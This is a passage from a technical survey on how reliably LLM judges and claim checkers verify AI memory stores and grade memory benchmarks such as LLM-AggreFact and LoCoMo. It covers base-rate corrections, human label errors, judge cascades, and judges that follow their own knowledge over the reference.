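Clef, second on the leaderboard, reached only 68.2 in this test. Its leaderboard score on RAGTruth is 87.3, close to Decider's 89.0. The two results don't contradict each other, because the leaderboard uses shorter claims and the prompts and model versions may also differ. But they do show that a high leaderboard position doesn't guarantee a high score on longer texts.

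Long, mostly correct texts are also hard to check within LLM-AggreFact. On AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences often has one wrong detail, Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33 and got 15 claims right that Reader A got wrong. Eight of those depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. This supports splitting long texts, but Reader C read each summary whole and did almost as well as GauntletScore on a sample of the same dataset. On WiCE, GauntletScore was too strict. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. Many of GauntletScore's mistakes came from rejecting fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing from the source.

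Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, had already found similar weaknesses in five earlier checkers tested on eleven datasets of summaries and answers. The checkers often disagreed with one another and misjudged the overall quality of systems. They were also biased against text that paraphrased its source heavily or drew on widely separated parts of it. A memory entry can easily do both, since it may compress several messages from different points in a long conversation.

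Every leading system scores lowest on ExpertQA, between 59.0 and 60.6, where guessing gets 50. Reader A accepted 70% of the dataset's supported claims and flagged 51% of its unsupported ones. Five strong models from five companies scored this close to each other and to chance, which is a reason to examine the labels as well as the models.

### Checking a store that is mostly right

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, but a reasonably good memory system produces far more supported facts than unsupported ones. Suppose a store holds 1,000 facts, the conversations support 950 of them, and a developer checks the store with Reader A. Averaged over the datasets in the full test, Reader A kept 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones.

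| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 846 | 17 | 863 |
| Flagged | 104 | 33 | 137 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Only 33 of the 137 flagged facts (24%) are actually unsupported. If the developer deletes every flagged fact, they lose about three supported facts for every unsupported one they remove. The store's factual precision is 95%, but the checker's verdicts put it at 86.3%. Accepting every fact would give a figure of 100%, which is closer to the true value.

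Checkers with better balanced accuracy do worse here. At the rates of Reader C, which has a reported precision of 76.7%, the developer would get 233 flags, 17% of them correct. At GauntletScore's rates on the full test (81.9% and 77.2%), the developer would get 211 flags, 18% of them correct. Both would catch about six more bad facts than Reader A but wrongly flag many more good ones. A checker that catches 66.6% of the bad facts would have to keep 96.5% of the good ones for half its flags to be correct.

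The developer can correct the total. Let p be the true share of supported facts, K the share of supported claims that the checker keeps, and C the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The checker accepts a share K of the supported facts and a share 1 − C of the unsupported ones, so the share it accepts overall is:

q = pK + (1 − p)(1 − C)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + C − 1) / (K + C − 1)

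In the example, p = (0.863 + 0.666 − 1) / (0.891 + 0.666 − 1) = 0.529 / 0.557, or 95%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

The correction makes the strong assumption that K and C are the same for the developer's facts as for the claims used to measure them. On the meeting summaries in TofuEval-MeetB, which are perhaps the closest match in the benchmark to notes on a conversation, Reader A kept 97.3% of supported claims and caught 64.7% of unsupported ones. With those rates, the correction would change the same reported 86.3% to 82% instead of 95%.

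K + C must also be greater than 1, meaning the checker must do better than chance. Checker B in the first section kept 80% of supported entries and caught 20% of unsupported ones, so its K + C − 1 is zero and no formula can recover the share of supported entries from its totals.

Dividing by 0.557 also makes any error in q, including chance variation, about 1.8 times larger. For a store of 100 entries like the one above, the corrected figure could easily be 11 points too high or too low. It can exceed 100%, as it would here if the checker accepted 92% of the entries. A figure above 100% is a sign that the store is small or that the assumed rates are wrong for it.

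A safer method, if the developer can pay for it, is to have people read a random sample of the accepted entries and another of the flagged ones, and record what share of each sample the source supports. In the example, these shares are about 98% and 76%, so the store's precision is 0.863 × 98% + 0.137 × 76%, or 95%. This method needs no benchmark rates. It also shows how many of the flags are worth acting on, which the formula can't do because it corrects only the total, not the individual verdicts.

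### When the human labels are wrong

Every rate so far was calculated on the assumption that the human label is correct. Seo and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,749 claims from fourteen datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had first removed about 45% of the original examples, which were either impossible to verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", or copied almost word for word from the source.

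Four large models then checked each remaining claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges examined the explanations behind these disagreements. One checked whether the explanation covered every important part of the claim, one whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and one whether each step was justified. All three judges approved an explanation for 344 claims, and two of the researchers read each of these, taking about four minutes per claim.

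They concluded that the original label was wrong for 117 claims (6.7% of the whole sample) and that 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong in only 68 cases. The two readers initially agreed on just 52% of the claims.

One claim was ambiguous because judging it required knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others were ambiguous because the source gave incomplete information, a phrase had two meanings, or it was unclear whether "1000.3" could fairly be reported as "1000".

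Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the models' ranking. Each score below is the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported claims.

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
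| R1-distilled Llama | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

The procedure somewhat favours general language models. Seo and colleagues checked a label only if at least one of four such models disagreed with it, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four accepted. They left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude may well make similar judgements. On the ambiguous claims, o1 scored only 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck scored 30.9, at least partly because the set consisted of claims on which large models had already disagreed with those labels. Still, two people confirmed every correction, and a change of three places in a ranking of nine is large.

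Bad labels may limit how high a checker can score on the leaderboard. A perfect checker would disagree with all 117 wrong labels and perhaps half of the 159 ambiguous ones, or 11% of the sample, so it would score about 89%. If LLM-AggreFact has a similar share of bad labels, they could account for roughly half the gap between the leaders' 79.5 and a perfect score. The highest achievable score may be even lower, because the leaderboard still includes the kinds of unverifiable statements that Seo and colleagues filtered out.

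Labels are less reliable in some datasets than in others. Seo and colleagues started with 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims from ExpertQA. After their review, 57 were supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous, so at least 21 of the 50 "unsupported" labels had changed. In AggreFact-CNN, at least 26 of 47 changed. The leading systems score lowest on these two datasets. Because so many labels changed, some of Reader A's 36 misses on AggreFact-CNN were probably correct verdicts, and GauntletScore's large lead on that dataset is somewhat suspect.

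### Combining several judges

Two checkers that make different mistakes might do better together, for example in a cascade, where a cheap model checks every claim and passes its low-confidence cases to an expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this with Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set, 45 from each dataset. Both researchers work for a company whose product includes claim checking, so they have a commercial interest in doing it cheaply.

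Jev was right and Astra wrong on 41 claims, and the reverse was true for 34. The cascade accepted Jev's verdict if its probability was far enough from 50%, and otherwise used Astra's. To avoid overstating the cascade's performance, the researchers chose the cut-off on some of the claims and tested it on others, then repeated this with many different splits of the claims.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per 1,000 claims |
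|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 76.8% | $0.05 |
| Cascade (30% passed to Astra) | 74.1 | 80.8% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8 | 85.9% | $8.93 |
| Perfect choice of claims to pass on | 82.9 | 87.9% | $1.60 |

The differences in accuracy among the first three rows could easily be due to chance. The cascade costs a third as much as Astra because it sends Astra fewer claims, not because it chooses them well. Sending about the same share at random scored 73.4 and cost $2.81. The cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev alone and scores 0.8 points higher, but Jev's own score changed by about that much between two runs on the same claims.

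The last row of the table shows how much better a cascade could be if it could always detect Jev's errors. Jev's probabilities are only a weak guide to those errors. Given one correct verdict and one wrong one, Jev is more confident in the correct one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Liu and colleagues found similar results in all five decision models they tested, with averages between 67% and 73%. Of the claims to which Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, people had labelled 29% as supported. Asking GPT-6 Sol to state its confidence didn't solve the problem, since 69% of its errors came with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

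When Do Rosario and Atef chose the cut-off on the same 495 claims they used to evaluate the cascade, its balanced accuracy rose to 75.8 and its cost dropped to $1.62. These figures exaggerate how well the cascade would do on new claims. Similarly, a developer who tunes a cascade on a small set of labelled memories should expect worse results on new ones.

Liu and colleagues had more success with cascades made only of decision models. They let the most accurate model decide first and passed its least confident verdicts to the next model. On the RAGTruth responses, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.7 to 84.6, two points above GPT-6 Sol, at a few percent of that model's cost. When the researchers used separate data to choose what share of verdicts to pass on, the results fell by at most half a point, although they had still picked the models and their order using all the data. Majority voting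 among the same three models did worse than the best model alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. On contradictions within a single text, no cascade did better than its best model.

Cheap judges can also vote with unequal weights. RAIM, a method that Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026, combines ten small open models with weights learned from labelled examples. It also uses the judges' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, RAIM's balanced accuracy on eight datasets was about 2.9 points lower than a frontier model's, at about 1/64 of the price.

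The best individual judges do not necessarily make the best panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared every possible panel of five and of seven from a pool of 32 models on four datasets, three of them from a collection of entailment-style tasks called ChaosNLI. In every case, some panels were more accurate than the one made up of the top-ranked judges. Some of the best replacements for judges in the top six ranked between 15th and 32nd individually. The gains were below one point, but they suggest that a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can help a panel more than another strong judge that makes the same ones.

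Combining models helps only to the extent that their blind spots differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models and general language models are "wrong in the same places" when they grade text against a rubric. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as if their mistakes had been unrelated. Choosing between their verdicts cannot correct those shared errors. Some of the 66 claims may be mislabelled, however, because two unlike models agreeing against the human label is much the same signal that led Seo and colleagues to their mislabelled claims.

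Agreement between checkers is more useful for deciding which claims to accept without further checks. GauntletScore calls its frontier model unless both decision models classify a claim as supported with high confidence. They did so for 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims, and the human label agreed on 98.7% of these. A developer could accept such entries and spend the money on checking the other four fifths.

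## When judges follow their own knowledge instead of the source

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, and one possible reason is that they learned the same facts in training. If a source conflicts with those facts, a judge may grade by its own knowledge instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judge still had to grade each answer by the reference in its prompt.

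### The swapped-reference experiment

One question is how many University of California schools there are. The correct reference is 10, and the swapped reference is 126. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write one answer to match each reference, then paired each answer with both references, making four combinations.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | Verdict based on the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
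| 10 | There are 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | There are 126 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 10 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 126 | There are 126 | Correct | Incorrect |

The judge only has to compare two numbers. Judges can also be too lenient towards vague answers, but that does not affect the results here because each answer clearly matches one reference or the other.

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of matching answers a judge accepts and the share of non-matching answers it rejects. Lee and colleagues calculated it with the original references and again with the swapped ones. A judge that always follows the reference scores 100% both times, while one that ignores the reference and grades against the real answer scores 100% with the originals and 0% with the swaps.

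A random swap replaces the reference with another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as a number for a number. The result is often absurd, such as a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap replaces the reference with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made up of. In both cases, the researchers kept only references that conflicted with the judge's own answer.

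The questions came from four datasets: 1,000 each from Natural Questions (Google searches), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which were reasoning versions, trained to work through a problem before they answer. The table shows results for eight judges on SciQ with random swaps. A perfect judge would score 100 in every column.

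| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Real answers rejected after the swap | Matching answers accepted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
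| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 23.1 | 47.1 |

(For the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, the last two columns average 84.5, slightly below the reported 85.2.)

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected nearly everything. After the swap, it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference and 86% of the real answers, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B more often ignored the reference and accepted 77% of the real answers. A memory checker that behaved like GPT-4o would discard good entries, while one that behaved like Qwen would keep entries that the conversation doesn't support.

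Random swaps on SciQ are the hardest case. Across the four datasets, GPT-4o lost 27 to 49 points with random swaps and 8 to 22 with plausible ones. Few real sources are as absurd as the random swaps, so the losses with plausible swaps are probably a better guide to ordinary use. The problem may be rare when the reference is right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one error in the 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts it checked. In that case, the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer to another reading of the question.

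### Evidence that the judge's knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues also used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference, on questions where that answer differed from the original reference. The gap between the two accuracy scores nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. On these questions, the original reference conflicted with the judges' own answers, yet they followed the reference about equally well, so disagreement alone was not enough to make them fail. They may have been unsure of their own answers, and some disagreements were small, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism" for the separation of church and state.

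The strength of the judge's knowledge seems to matter more. Every judge's gap was larger when the swapped reference was a famous name, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it was an obscure one. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o judged correctly at first but incorrectly when told to reason step by step. In all 50, its written reasoning showed it using its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the *Jungle Book* case, it noted that the answer repeated the reference, objected that the real enemy was Shere Khan, and marked the answer incorrect.

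*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found a similar bias in a task closer to memory checking. It paired claims with random sentences that did not support them, and models were still more likely to label a claim as entailed if they recognised it as true from their training. A judge with this bias would approve a well-known fact that the user never mentioned.

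### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the weakness. Their results support this for models that answer without extended reasoning. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, while the much smaller Qwen-3-4B lost 44.

The results show a serious weakness in many LLM judges, but those for the reasoning models indicate that not all judges share it. The 30-billion-parameter version lost 14 points on SciQ, while the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40, and the larger one also lost less on the other three datasets. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with random swaps and at most 1.3 with plausible ones.

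Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee the improvement. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) had models judge whether arguments were logically valid. The reasoning model Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking was 28 points less accurate when logic conflicted with intuition than when the two agreed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 1.4 points.

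Newer judges follow correct references well. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers about statistics from a collection of solar-cell data, and 99.4% of its verdicts were right when it had the reference answers. This result does not show what a judge does when a reference contradicts its own knowledge, because the references were correct and the judge had no easy way to know the figures itself.

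Some recent judges make the opposite mistake and trust the information in their prompt too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer document had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In one version, they also saw a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

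| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also raised false alarms again. A developer who sends a memory checker both a conversation and a label such as "verified" could run into the same problem, because the checker may follow the label rather than the conversation.

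### What changes to the prompt achieve

Lee and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o with four changes to the prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was swapped, averaged here over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
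| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The direct instruction helped most with random swaps but still left a loss of 24 points. Reasoning roughly halved the loss with plausible swaps, but on SciQ with random swaps it increased the loss from 49 to 66 points. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts what they know, but they did not test this.

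Direct instructions work much better on newer models, at least when the models are answering questions instead of judging answers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, documents containing false statements about films and other subjects. When told to use only the document, the models repeated the falsehood almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they repeated it 6% to 71% of the time.

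The order of the steps matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99% of the time when it saw the statement straight away, but 85% when it had already given its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method in which the judge answers the question first and then uses its answer as a reference, which helps when that answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. A judge that checks support should therefore not answer the question first.

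Some prompts deliberately allow outside knowledge. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, includes an instruction to mark common knowledge as supported. That may be reasonable for a chatbot's answers, but in a memory check it would lead the judge to mark commonplace statements as supported even if the user never made them.

A judge that strictly follows an incomplete reference can score correct answers too low. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that people had found factually correct but that were wrong according to the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

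### Prior belief in fact-checking

A fact-checker has a harder task than a support checker because its evidence may be wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models weigh evidence against their prior beliefs. The researchers first asked each model several times, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted the model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time.

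They then showed the model either accurate evidence or a version that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the truth. They also tested true claims about events that happened after the models' training, keeping only those the models had first misjudged. The table covers confident verdicts.

| Model | Right verdict kept despite false evidence | Wrong verdict corrected by accurate evidence | Wrong verdict on a new event corrected |
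|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

Sun and colleagues rate DeepSeek-V3 highest because it resists false evidence and still accepts a fair amount of correction. For a support checker, though, resisting false evidence would be a mistake, since its verdict should follow the source even when the source is wrong. The results show that a good fact-checker is not automatically a good support checker, but they don't show how the models would behave if told to judge only by the evidence, because the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge.

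Accurate evidence corrected 67% of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes when its verdicts without evidence had varied, compared with 41% when it had been confident.

### Outdated, fictional and private facts

The risk is greatest when a source records something that differs from common knowledge. Suppose Priya is writing a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may reject the correct entry "In Priya's novel, Lyon is the capital of France". It may also accept "Paris is the capital of France", although she never said so.

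Judges can reject old facts even when they are correct. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested four judges at a strict threshold, without giving them reference answers. The judges accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day states, but only 13% to 45% of those about former states such as Yugoslavia. For disputed facts, a developer could store "Priya thinks that the treaty failed" instead of "The treaty failed". The judge would then only have to decide what Priya thinks, though none of these experiments tested whether that helps.

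Most facts about a user, such as where Meena works, are private, so a model has not learned them in training. A judge should therefore have less prior belief to rely on and be more likely to follow the conversation. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested judges on private facts.

Two results indirectly support the idea that judges follow the source on private facts, which they can't know from training. In *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer from a passage 43% of the time for events before the end of its training data, and 92% of the time for later events. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that when judges check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, they tend to compare them with values shown in the prompt. Like private facts, those values are specific to one case. Sun and colleagues' results are less encouraging,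 because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 accepted accurate evidence less often for new events than for older ones.

Private facts can also conflict with what a judge expects. If Priya mentions that her cat is 31 years old, the judge may treat the age as an error and reject an entry that records it correctly. Developers can test for this by adding true but surprising statements to sample conversations and checking whether the judge accepts the matching entries.

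## How judges grade answers given from memory on LoCoMo

In the swapped-reference experiment, the researchers deliberately gave judges wrong reference answers. LoCoMo, the most common test of agent memory, also contains wrong reference answers, though by accident, and its judge is unlikely to notice them. The memory system reads long conversations and then answers questions about them. The judge sees only the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. Without the conversation or the memory store, it can't check the reference or tell whether the system remembered its answer or guessed.

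### Ten conversations and 1,540 questions

The questions usually come from LoCoMo, a benchmark released in 2024. It has 1,986 questions about ten synthetic two-person conversations that average about 24,000 tokens. Researchers often leave out the 446 questions that the conversations don't answer. The remaining 1,540 ask for a single fact, a combination of facts, a date or duration, or an inference that needs wider context.

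*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) gives an example of an error that the test catches. On 8 May 2023, a speaker, Caroline, says she went to a support group "yesterday". The question is when she went, and the reference answer is 7 May. One memory system had stored the date of the message but dropped the word "yesterday", so it answered 8 May.

LoCoMo mostly tests simple recall. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculate that 94% of its questions need evidence from at most two sessions, and that none depends on a fact that changed later. A system could therefore score well on LoCoMo and still tell Priya that Meena works in Lyon after Meena has moved to Paris.

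A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the memory store lacks the fact. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the relevant sessions in place and added irrelevant ones. On another benchmark, LongMemEval, systems using the HippoRAG memory method lost 16 to 20 points. They note that an answer may also be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous or the judge made a mistake, so a tester who wants to know what a system stored has to inspect the store itself.

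### A prompt that asks for generosity

Many researchers grade LoCoMo answers with a prompt from the public code of Mem0, the memory system described in the first section. A paper by You and colleagues reprints it in full. The judge must write a one-sentence explanation, then label the answer "correct" or "wrong". The prompt tells the judge that an answer may be much longer than the reference, and to be generous and accept it "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer" ("gold" means reference). For questions about time, the judge should accept any wording that refers to the same date or period.

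The example question in the prompt is what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer is "A shell necklace". Read literally, the instruction would allow "You brought back a souvenir". Similarly, a judge could accept "Meena works at one of the company's offices" when the reference is "at the Lyon office".

The instruction addresses a real problem, because counting shared words is much too strict. In *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026), a person graded 100 LoCoMo answers and judged 71 correct. A standard measure of word overlap gave the same answers an average of 0.41 out of 1, and its correlation with the person's verdicts was 0.55. The correlation was 0.83 for an LLM judge with Mem0's prompt.

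### Wrong references and vague answers

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the LoCoMo test. It reports that 99 of the 1,540 questions (6.4%) have errors in their reference answers that would make the scores wrong. One reference answer calls a car a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption of the shared picture calls it a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search term someone used to find the picture, and no memory system sees that term. Another reference places "last Saturday" on a Sunday. In 24 questions, the benchmark attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

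Penfield Labs concludes that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%. That limit would hold with a strict judge, but a lenient one might accept "a red sports car" for the Ferrari because the topic is the same. Such leniency could hide some of the faults in the references.

The auditors also wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and graded them with GPT-4o-mini, the judge model in many published evaluations, and the usual prompts. The result depended on the type of error:

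| Type of wrong answer | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| Right topic, but none of the specific details | 62.8% |
| Specific error, such as a wrong name or date | About 11% |

Penfield Labs doesn't say in the article whether it has a commercial interest in memory systems. It has published the full list of 99 errors, its method and its scripts, so others can check the results.

The next table compares the vague answers' scores with scores that You et al. list for the same number of LoCoMo questions. You et al. took several of their scores from earlier papers. LangMem, Zep and Nemori are memory systems like Mem0. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

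| Answers from | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple retrieval of conversation passages | 30.2 |
| LangMem | 51.3 |
| Zep | 58.5 |
| Mem0 | 61.3 |
| **Deliberately vague wrong answers** | **62.8** |
| GPT-4o-mini with the whole conversation in its prompt | 72.3 |
| Nemori | 74.4 |
| You and colleagues' slowest method, which rereads the conversation for each question | 78.4 |

A score of about 60% is not, on its own, evidence that a system remembered anything specific, though Mem0's answers may still have been specific and correct.

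The 63% figure is the judge's acceptance rate for one kind of wrong answer, not the margin of error of a total score, so it doesn't support Penfield Labs' stronger claim that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted. If two systems give vague answers equally often, the judge's leniency raises both scores and may leave their order unchanged. The comparison becomes unfair when one system gives a vague guess for a missing memory and the other answers "I don't know".

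Differences in procedure also make scores hard to compare. Penfield Labs points out that researchers use different answer prompts and sometimes different models, and that several people have failed to reproduce published results. Mem0 scores 61.3 in the table by You and colleagues but 49.7 in Shu and colleagues' experiments, which used a newer model to write the answers and included the unanswerable questions.

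### What 93% agreement hides

In Shu and colleagues' comparison, the judge agreed with the person on 93 of the 100 answers. That looks much more reassuring, but the rate of agreement differed between correct and wrong answers.

| Human verdict | Answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Wrong | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The judge rejected 2 of the 71 correct answers (3%) and accepted 5 of the 29 wrong ones (17%), for a balanced accuracy of 90%. The five wrong answers it accepted involved incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and the two correct answers it rejected were valid paraphrases. Because there were only 29 wrong answers, the true rate at which it accepts wrong answers could easily be anywhere from 8% to 35%.

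Raw agreement can also look high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. In Shu and colleagues' sample, chance would produce agreement on about 60% of the answers, and kappa is 0.82. The judge therefore did much better than chance, but kappa combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show that the judge was lenient.

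### How both results can be true

The two results differ mainly because the judges were given different kinds of wrong answers. Penfield Labs wrote vague ones to expose the judge's weakness, while Shu and colleagues used answers from a memory system, which were probably more specific. In a separate review of 100 LoCoMo errors by their system, 46% gave a wrong detail or confused who or what the question was about. For example, the system named "Catan" as someone's favourite video game when the reference was "Xenoblade Chronicles". Another 19% got a date or number wrong, and in 18% the system wrongly said it had no information. A judge can easily reject most of these errors by comparing them with the reference.

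The figures would be consistent if about one in eight wrong answers were vague, because a judge that accepts 63% of vague answers and 11% of specific errors would then accept 17% of all wrong answers. Shu and colleagues may also have had a better judge, since their default model was newer than GPT-4o-mini.

The same score can correspond to very different shares of correct answers, depending on the type of wrong answers a system gives. In Shu and colleagues' sample, a score of 74% corresponded to 71% correct answers. A system that answered only a third of the questions correctly and gave vague answers to the rest would also score about 74% if the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers and 63% of the vague ones.

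The answer prompt therefore matters as much as the grading prompt. The Mem0 answer prompt that You and colleagues reprint instructs the model to be specific, use fewer than five or six words, and reply "NONE" if the memories are insufficient. These instructions should keep vague answers rare. A developer who replaced them with a request for full, helpful sentences might get a higher score without improving the memory.

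An answer's length may also sway a judge. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when models judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, their verdicts can depend heavily on the passage's length and on superficial word cues. Grading answers given from memory is a different task, but a long answer that repeats words from the question could mislead a judge in a similar way.

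### Other checks against people

LongMemEval, another popular benchmark, uses GPT-4o as its judge and reports more than 97% agreement with human experts. Like the 93% on LoCoMo, this is an overall figure and doesn't measure how the judge would treat deliberately vague answers.

Penfield Labs notes that each question in LongMemEval-S, the common version of LongMemEval, comes with about 115,000 tokens of conversation, which many current models can read at once. The test therefore measures how well a model finds something in a long prompt as much as how well a system remembers, and a better judge can't fix that.

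An LLM judge depends unusually heavily on the reference answer when it grades answers about personal memories. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge can't answer questions about a user's private facts on its own, so if the reference is wrong, the judge will probably reject the right answer.

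Removing the reference does not solve the problem either, because judges can be too generous without one. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) reached this conclusion in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* by testing judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. On LoCoMo, the judge has a reference and is still too generous, most likely because it is instructed to accept answers on the same topic.

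### Showing the judge the conversation

One remedy is to let the judge read the source. In *MemArena*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated 15 days in the lives of 50 people and generated 1,523 questions. The simulator records which conversations contain the evidence for each question, so the judge can read them along with the reference answer and the answer being graded.

The prompt describes the reference as only a hint and the conversation as the truth. The judge must reject an answer that contradicts the conversation, misses the key fact or adds invented details. With these instructions, it should reject "Meena works at one of the company's offices". If it were given the Ferrari question, it could also detect that the conversation never gives the car's model.

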